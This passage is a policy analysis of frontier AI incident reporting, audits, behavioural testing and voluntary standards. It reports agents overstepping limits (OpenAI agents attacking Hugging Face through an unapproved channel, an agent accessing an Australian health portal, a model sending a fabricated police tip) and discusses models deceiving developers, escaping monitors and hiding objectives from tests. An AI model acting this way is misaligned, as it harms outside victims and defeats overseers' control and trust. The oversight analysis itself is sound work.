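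Binding law also influences what companies do under voluntary agreements. Hersey found that companies' reports under the G7 code emphasised EU legislation as a source for their practices. Some apparently voluntary cooperation may therefore be preparation for binding law.

Critics worry that nonbinding agreements take the place of law, because a government that has signed a declaration can claim to have acted. The summits partly support this worry, since governments still have no shared threshold for unacceptable risk after three years and four declarations. At the Shenzhen summit, President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" but accepted that the technology needs watching. For a government with that view, talks and voluntary promises may be the goal rather than a first step toward law.

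It is hard to prove that a nonbinding agreement prevented a binding one, since nobody knows what governments would have done without the nonbinding one. The United States might have refused a treaty anyway. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The evidence so far favours a narrower version of the supporters' argument. Soft agreements have helped shape binding rules where a legislature already wanted to act, as in Brussels and Sacramento, but they have not led governments to make binding commitments to each other. The US–China dialogue could be useful in the same limited way. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the two countries agreed on tests, each could require those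 tests under its own law without waiting for a treaty.

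## How are incidents reported and compliance checked?

Governments usually learn about incidents involving a model from the company that trained it, so the EU and the three US states with frontier AI laws require developers to report serious ones. Their definitions of a serious incident differ, so a company may have to report an event under EU law but not under California law. Mandatory outside checks on whether developers follow their own rules are less common, and Illinois will not require the first yearly audits until 2028.

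### What a developer must report

The EU row in the table covers models with systemic risk. Article 55 of the AI Act does not set a reporting deadline in days, so the row's deadlines come from the Code of Practice and apply to companies that signed its safety chapter.

| | Reportable incident | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also names serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay. Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
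| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same term | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Same term | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |

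The California and Illinois entries follow the statutory text published by AGORA and the Illinois General Assembly. For New York, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, gives the deadline. IRMI, an insurance publisher, describes the yearly summary. All three states exempt the individual reports from public-records requests.

The state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

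- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

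Most items on this list require actual harm. If spies copied the weights of a leading model and the theft injured nobody, the developer would not have to report it to any of the three states. A company that signed the EU Code would have to report it within five days. A narrow definition spares officials many trivial reports. But the California legislature wanted reports so that the government could respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, and a definition that mostly requires harm serves that aim poorly.

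The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, while Illinois's runs from the moment the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If engineers find strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and the company confirms it on 20 March, the report would be due by 4 March in Illinois, but the company could argue that it has until 4 April in California.

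If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to alert an authority that can act, such as the police. The ordinary report can be brief, with the date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company attacked by an AI agent can report the attack without waiting for the developer to do so.

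### The October 2026 practices

Federal agencies have since written a broader, non-binding definition. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices concern "SI control incidents", where "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". According to National Law Review (2026), such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight.

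A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, while an ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its information. One event can be both, for example when an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's server. But a control incident need not involve hacking. An agent might make an unauthorised payment or operate machinery in a way nobody approved.

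A control incident need not involve injury. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The practices therefore cover many warning signs that the state laws leave out.

The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to disclosure:

1. Limit each agent's access to the systems and data it needs, and assume that it will find any mistake in the set-up.
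2. Prepare staff through drills and risk assessments, bring in outside auditors, and start a training run only if senior leaders accept the risk.
3. Monitor the model, its software, the host computer and the network for unexpected activity.
4. Keep agents away from the monitors and logs, and have red teams attack the monitors.
5. Preserve evidence, including model weights and tamper-resistant logs, and have people verify the key facts.
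6. Stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones.
7. Resume only after checking that the repaired controls work, for instance by replaying the incident to see whether they would have caught it.
8. Tell the organisations whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target.
9. Meet all legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST's testing centre and the NSA.
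10. Inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

Recovery is harder when an incident happens during training. If the developer penalises only the escapes that its monitors detect, the model may learn to escape in ways the monitors miss. The seventh practice is therefore to have recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

The definition has a gap because it counts an agent as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, which excludes an agent that obeys malicious text planted on a website. The distinction helps engineers, because a model that departs from its task needs a different repair from one that an attacker has tricked, but it helps victims much less. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, makes this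 objection and adds that the listed monitoring layers omit the accounts and access tokens through which deployed agents act. Mitiga has an interest in the argument because it sells security to potential victims, but the list does omit these layers. They matter because a bank, for example, can see which account an agent used even if it cannot see inside the vendor's model.

Practical problems also make AI incidents harder to investigate. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several services. MeriTalk also reports a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs as evidence and protecting the sensitive information in them.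 NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide but has set no deadline.

### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents under test had joined the attack. They had communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved.

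California had the only state frontier AI law in force at the time. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage, so the attack could qualify under that law only as deception by a model. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. But California would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, rather than merely using a channel it had failed to notice, and that their conduct revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, even though it was among the most serious known incidents of its kind.

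If the attack did qualify, the deadline depended on the law:

| Rule | Latest report, counting from 20 July | Did the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | 23 July | No, neither law was in force |
| EU Code of Practice | 25 July | Disputed, because the model was still in testing |
| California SB 53 | 4 August | Only if the agents' conduct met the deception test |
| October practices | No fixed date | No, the agencies published them later, and they are voluntary |

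The second case involved a Medicare portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal in June, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, a delay that TechRadar puts at 84 days. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour limit for reporting, but it runs from when the developer learns of the incident, not from the incident itself, so the two periods are not directly comparable.

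The New York and Illinois laws might not have helped Australia even if they had taken effect earlier. Unauthorised access to a health portal counts as a critical safety incident only if the developer has lost control of the model and someone dies or is injured as a result, if the access causes catastrophic harm, or if it involves the kind of deception described above. Even if the incident had been reportable, the notice would have gone to officials in Albany and Springfield. Outside the 24-hour rule for emergencies, the California and Illinois laws do not require a developer to alert the victim or a foreign government. The EU Code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches might have applied, subject to the same dispute over testing, but that report would have gone to Brussels.

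The eighth October practice comes closest to what Australia needed because it asks the developer to notify the affected organisation directly. But OpenAI could still have waited without breaking any rule. A binding duty to notify victims within a few days of discovery would fill this gap, and would be a small burden on a developer once it had identified the victims.

A reporting deadline helps only once somebody notices the incident. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July and that the company did not detect it for 72 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. By the article's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The article's own tally of all such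 events exceeds 80, but nobody has verified it.

Congress is considering two narrower responses. One Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create a five-member federal body to investigate major incidents. It would have no regulatory powers, so companies might speak to it more freely than to an agency that can fine them. Its findings could also help other developers avoid repeating the same mistake.

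### Illinois's yearly audits

Incident reports reveal compliance problems only after something has gone wrong. Illinois will also require routine independent audits of frontier developers, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first such state requirement. New York's RAISE bill originally required audits too, but legislators removed that provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

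From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before this requirement applies. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

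The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive a redacted version, so they may have to judge a disputed finding without seeing all the evidence.

Auditors check whether a company complies with its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can pass easily. They can still catch failures that outsiders would miss, such as a safeguard that was described but never put in place or a risk assessment finished after the release. The audit is a useful check on the vague and quietly revised promises in many safety frameworks, but it does not strengthen those promises.

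### What an auditor needs

In its 2024 *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, listed four conditions for useful outside scrutiny: sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. An auditor also needs a standard for judging what it finds.

Illinois gives auditors fairly broad access. They may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets that competitors and spies would want, but make it harder to analyse large logs or return to the evidence later. The act mentions materials but does not expressly mention the model, so a developer might resist a request to run new tests.

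To keep audits independent, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even with a fixed fee. Legislators could weaken this incentive by having the regulator choose the auditor and recover the cost from developers. New York and Illinois already make developers share the cost of regulation, so this method of payment would not be new.

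The weakest part of the Illinois act's audit requirement is its standard, which calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed rules on what counts as sufficient evidence, but auditors of frontier AI have none as settled. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same company and disagree about whether it had "substantially complied". The voluntary White House Accord, whose signatories promised to hire outside auditors, has the same problem.

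Two California bills from the 2025–26 session addressed auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models against safety standards. Developers of certified models would have gained protection in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This protection could attract companies to the voluntary scheme, but certifiers competing for customers might be lenient. The state would have to withdraw a lenient certifier's designation before it certified many unsafe models.

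As introduced, California's AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, made them enrol before performing audits required by state law, restricted conflicts of interest and let people report misconduct. A register would help a regulator exclude dishonest auditors, but it would not by itself give auditors more access or a clearer standard. Because SB 53 does not require an audit, the register would also have had little effect on frontier developers unless another California law did.

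### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit can come months after a dangerous decision. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so regardless of what other companies did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI, an Indian news agency.

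An evaluator who works alongside the developers could watch a training run, question a decision before release and see incidents that never reach the public. In July, such an evaluator might have noticed the agents' unauthorised communication before OpenAI traced the attack, if they had access to the logs and time to read them.

Close access can also weaken independence, because an embedded evaluator depends on the company for information and may come to share its colleagues' assumptions. A public contract could reduce this risk by letting the evaluator report serious concerns to the government and publish findings without the company's approval. It should also bar the company from ending the arrangement over an unwelcome finding. Without such terms, the pledge mainly adds another source of advice that the company can ignore.

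### Can tests of behaviour prove that a model is safe?

Even an independent auditor with full access to test results may be unable to answer the most important questions, such as whether a model has a hidden objective. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and conclude that behavioural tests, which observe only what a model does, cannot rule out such an objective. A model that hides an objective during testing may produce the same record as one that has none.

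A short calculation shows why. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has a hidden objective. Let h be the chance that a model with such an objective passes, and s the chance that a model without one passes. The probability of a hidden objective after a pass is:

(p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × s)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If models always pass the test, with or without a hidden objective, a pass leaves that estimate at 10%. If models with a hidden objective pass only half the time and other models always pass, a pass lowers the estimate to about 5%. Testing therefore helps when concealment is imperfect. But nobody knows how often a new model with a hidden objective would pass, and Bengio and colleagues found that models had become better at telling tests from real use.

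Seth and Sankarapu's objection concerns claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden objective" or "this model cannot help build a weapon". A failed attempt to bring out an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for detecting a capability or measuring bias. If a model breaks into a simulated network, for example, the test has shown that it can.

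One proposal would supplement behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. For example, a linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer. In one experiment, probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, teams with tools for studying a model's internals uncovered hidden objectives better than a team that lacked access to the data.

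These results are promising but limited. In the first experiment, researchers knew which responses were deceptive, whereas an auditor would be looking for something unknown. The second result may be partly due to data access, not just the tools. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that the study of model internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

One reply is that the laws require less than the paper's title suggests. SB 53, for example, does not require proof that a model has no hidden objective. But the paper's argument is about what an outsider can verify, not what satisfies a statute. A developer can therefore comply with the law while its reports reassure the public more than the evidence justifies.

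Engineers can also build controls that work even if the model has harmful aims, so that safety depends less on knowing whether it does. The October practices are designed this way, on the assumption that agents will look for weaknesses. This is safer than trusting a clean test record, but it works only if the controls hold, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic failed in the summer of 2026.

Seth and Sankarapu based their ratings on the access that outside testers could routinely obtain under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Access has since improved on paper, as the European Commission can now demand access to a model and two leading developers have promised to host evaluators. Those evaluators would be well placed to try the proposed internal checks, because they could compare a model before and after training without taking its weights off the premises.

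## How do voluntary profiles fit with binding law?

Auditors need a standard to judge a developer against, and most of the detailed standards for frontier AI are voluntary. A profile has no legal force of its own but can gain some when a statute, court or contract refers to it. How much it gains depends on the wording. The weakest wording only requires developers to disclose how they use such documents, while the strongest requires regulators to presume that a developer following one complies with the law.

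### Disclosure in California

SB 53 only requires disclosure. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Brookings describes this as a duty to show alignment with standards, but the text does not require that. A developer could write that it had considered the AI RMF and the Berkeley profile and adopted neither.

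A developer must comply with its own framework, so following any outside standard it commits to there becomes a legal duty. If a company promises to complete the Berkeley profile's nine minimum steps before every release and then skips the red-teaming step, California can seek a penalty, even though no statute mentions the profile. A company that writes only that the profile "informs" its work takes on almost no obligation.

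Voluntary documents can also satisfy some of the act's reporting duties. A system card, for example, can serve as a transparency report. For incident reports, the full act in AGORA lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the designated federal standards is "deemed in compliance" to the extent that it meets them, but violates state law if it does not meet them.

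Voluntary federal guidance could become binding on any developer that opted in. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are a poor candidate for this because they set no deadline for reporting an incident, while SB 53 sets one of 15 days.

### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Texas's 2025 AI act offers a defence that refers to NIST's Generative AI Profile. The act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a few practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a court cannot hold a company liable for a violation that the company discovered through feedback, testing such as red-teaming, state agency guidelines or an internal review. The profile matters only for the internal review, which a company can rely on if it "substantially complies with the most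 recent version" of the profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

Suppose an internal review finds that one team deliberately built a hiring tool to reject older applicants. The company has a defence if it substantially complies with the profile. If a red team had found the problem instead, the company would have a defence without following any framework. If the attorney general had found it first, following the profile would probably not have helped. The law firm Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* reads the provision more broadly, treating substantial compliance as a defence in itself. The grammar favours the narrower reading, because the condition about the profile modifies "an internal review process".

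Substantial compliance is also hard to define. The profile suggests just over 200 actions and lets each organisation choose among them, so a company that adopts 60 for good reasons might comply as fully as one that adopts 180.

The defence in Texas's act is of little use to a frontier developer facing a claim about a biological weapon or an escaped AI agent. The act imposes no general duty to manage catastrophic risks, and the defence doesn't protect a company from claims under other laws.

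Colorado's act on discrimination by high-risk AI systems gave frameworks a larger role. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) created an affirmative defence for a company that discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with both the "latest version" of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The company could instead use a framework that the attorney general had designated, or another recognised framework whose standards were at least substantially equivalent to the act's requirements. Unlike in Texas, the company had to follow a framework no matter how it discovered the violation. It had to prove that it met the conditions, and the defence applied only to actions by the attorney general.

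According to LexBlog, Colorado's act also used the AI RMF to help determine whether a company's risk-management policy was reasonable. The state replaced the act before it took effect, so no company used the defence.

Colorado's replacement law appears to have dropped the affirmative defence for following the NIST framework. The heading of the enforcement section in *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) lists a right to cure violations but no affirmative defence. A guide from GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, states that following the framework is "no longer a codified legal defense" in Colorado. The official summary of the bill as introduced describes a 60-day period for curing a violation where possible (Colorado General Assembly, *SB26-189*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

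The defence would have had much less purpose under the new law anyway. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) reports that the law eliminates mandatory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. National Law Review adds that it removes the duty of care.

The new law does give legal effect to another voluntary document, the acceptable-use policy. A general-purpose chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and its acceptable-use policy prohibits such use. A developer's own terms therefore help determine whether the law applies to its chatbot.

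### Codes and harmonised standards in the EU

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act let a provider "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard has a stronger effect, because Article 40 gives a provider that follows one a presumption of compliance.

The Code of Practice and harmonised standards differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. A signatory to the code may still have to convince the AI Office that its measures are adequate, whereas a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply unless the office shows otherwise.

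A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta is in this position, and so is xAI for the transparency and copyright duties. Either could submit a risk assessment based on the Berkeley profile. Barrett and colleagues wrote the profile partly to make compliance with the AI Act easier, and a supporting document maps their guidance to the Act. But a mapping shows only that two texts cover the same subject, so the Commission would still have to decide whether the company's tests were good enough.

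ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of compliance either, because it is not a harmonised standard. The presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal.

No standard for general-purpose models appears to have reached that stage by early December 2026. The Commission's 2023 request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC concerned high-risk systems, and delays to those standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Code may therefore remain the main way to demonstrate compliance for years. The wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2) suggests that once a standard for models appears, providers can no longer rely on the Code in the same way. Signatories might then have to reorganise their evidence around the standard.

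### Reasonable care and contracts

A profile can matter even where no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, an injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. American courts consider what others in the industry do, but common practice does not settle whether a company took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the crews of two tugboats missed weather warnings because they had no working radios, and the tugs lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy.

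Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. Suppose a red-team exercise costs $2 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $10 million (0.01 × $1 billion), so a court would have good reason to find a developer negligent for skipping the exercise.

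The Berkeley profile could help a claimant show that experts knew about a danger and how to reduce it. For example, its warning about sandbox escapes would make it hard for a developer to call such an escape unforeseeable. Following the profile would help the developer's defence but would not guarantee success. Complying with SB 53 would not guarantee success either, because the act leaves duties under other laws in place. American courts do not appear to have decided how much weight to give the AI RMF or its profiles.

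A contract can make a voluntary document directly binding. For example, a hospital could require its AI supplier to follow the AI RMF or keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and claim damages if the supplier fails to do so. People outside the contract, such as victims of a cyberattack, could rarely enforce these promises.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency could therefore use its purchasing terms to exempt one company from part of the state law, without a vote in Congress.

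### One safety test under four sets of rules

Much of the work companies do under a voluntary profile can also serve as evidence of legal compliance. The table compares what the Berkeley profile, the Code of Practice, SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act require when a large developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

| | Berkeley profile | Code of Practice | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
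|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A minimum step (Measure 1.1) | Required for models with systemic risk | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides, subject to federal minimum requirements |
| Outside checks | Recommended | Independent evaluators normally take part | Developer describes how it uses them | Yearly auditor; very large developers also need a licensed verifier |
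| Who sets the threshold | Developer (Map 1.5) | Developer, with a safety margin that the AI Office can challenge | Developer | Developer; a verifier judges whether a very large developer's framework is adequate |
| Who sees the results | Mostly the public, with sensitive details left out | AI Office, in a Model Report before release | Public, in a summary no later than release | Public, in a transparency report; the verifier also reports to the government |

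In the invented biology study described earlier, the measured gain was 8 percentage points, the margin of error was about 17, and the company's threshold was 10. The company's records of the test design, raw results, safeguards and release decision would be useful under all four sets of rules, but would not always lead to the same conclusion under each.

The Berkeley profile would have the company keep tracking the risk, because the result is too uncertain to dismiss it.

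SB 53 could allow the release if the company's framework prohibits it only when the measured gain exceeds 10 points. The company would still have to publish a summary of the assessment and its results. A summary that gave the 8-point gain but omitted the margin of error could be materially misleading.

The Code would probably require more work, since the company must leave a safety margin and explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. That would be difficult if its study can't rule out a 25-point gain, so the company would need a larger study or stronger safeguards.

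The study would help an auditor under the FRONTIER Act, but it would not be enough on its own for a verifier to compare benefits with catastrophic risk, because it measures success at harmless substitute tasks rather than the probability of an attack.

The most efficient approach would be to design the study to meet the Code's requirements, then use the results for California's public summary. A test that satisfies the company's own framework in California might be too weak for the AI Office.

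### Where profiles and laws do not match

The documents cover different risks. Suppose 500 employers use hiring software built on the same model, and the software unfairly rejects disabled applicants. Barrett and colleagues' profile includes correlated bias and discrimination among its factors for severe harm, and the Code requires signatories to look for systemic risks to fundamental rights. Such discrimination falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act also concentrates on catastrophic risk. A developer that designed its process around California law alone could miss the problem, while one that found it by using the profile would get no credit for this under SB 53.

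Each company also sets its own risk tolerance. A legislature that gives a defence to every company that follows a profile therefore protects strict and lax companies equally. It could avoid this by setting a maximum tolerance or by having a regulator approve each company's tolerance.

Voluntary documents can also change faster than the statutes that refer to them. The Texas statute refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile. If NIST removed information integrity from the profile's twelve risks, the conditions for the defence would change without a vote by state legislators. But if the statute named a fixed version, the defence could soon depend on outdated advice, since the legislature meets in regular session only every two years.

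The EU handles this problem better, because a harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it. California has a similar safeguard for federal guidance on incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services must revoke the designation of any guidance that no longer meets the law's conditions. Both arrangements let technical documents change while keeping a public body responsible for their legal effect.

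### Anthropic's two frameworks

A developer can also separate its legal duties from its voluntary policy, as Anthropic has done with its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that the framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026.

Using two separate documents lets a company keep its legal commitments precise and still publish goals that it might not reach. With a single document, the company has a reason to leave out experimental or ambitious promises, because a stricter framework creates more legal risk under SB 53.

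People who read only Anthropic's voluntary policy may mistake its promises for legal commitments. Changes to the framework that Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties are also harder to trace. Anthropic publishes redlines of the voluntary policy, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the framework from the portal that hosts it. Readers can see what the company says it changed but cannot check this against the old wording.

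Anthropic's separation of its Responsible Scaling Policy from its SB 53 framework might not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". This definition depends on a document's content rather than its title, and much of the Responsible Scaling Policy appears to fit it. The attorney general could argue that the two documents together form Anthropic's framework. Anthropic could reply that the act requires "a" framework and lets the company choose which document serves that purpose.

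OpenAI may face the same question about its separate Frontier Governance Framework. Both companies could reduce the uncertainty by marking which commitments they regard as legally binding and keeping every earlier version online.

### Do profiles help or delay legislation?

In 2023, Barrett and colleagues called developing standards "just a first step" and said mandatory standards should follow. They pointed to two bills in Congress that took a standards-based approach, but neither became law.

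California provides better support for their view. In SB 53's findings, the legislature noted that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature could model its requirements on voluntary practice, and the uneven results gave it a reason to make reporting mandatory.

Others worry that profiles delay legislation, a criticism also made of international declarations. NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023, and almost four years later Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The timing alone is weak evidence that profiles caused the delay, since disputes over preemption and a change of president also slowed Congress.

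Legal defences strengthen this concern, because a legislature that protects companies for following a flexible framework gives up some enforcement power before anyone has shown that the framework reduces harm. In Colorado, however, legislators removed the defence along with many of the duties, so the AI RMF did not replace regulation there. Companies can still follow the framework, but they now have less legal reason to do so.

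A third view is that profiles and codes supply details that statutes cannot. Article 55 of the AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations, but legislators could not keep a useful list of those up to date. The Code specifies more of the method, and the European Commission has started to interpret the Code almost as if it were legislation. In its October 2026 report on Commitment 8, the Commission even considers *effet utile*, the EU law principle that a provision should have practical effect.

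The third view is the most convincing for technical methods, because experts can revise a test faster and with more knowledge than a legislature can. It is much less convincing for risk tolerance. How much danger the public should accept is a political decision, yet both the profiles and SB 53 leave it to the developer. The British parliamentary committee's proposal divides the work more sensibly, because ministers would make that decision and experts would handle the technical evidence.
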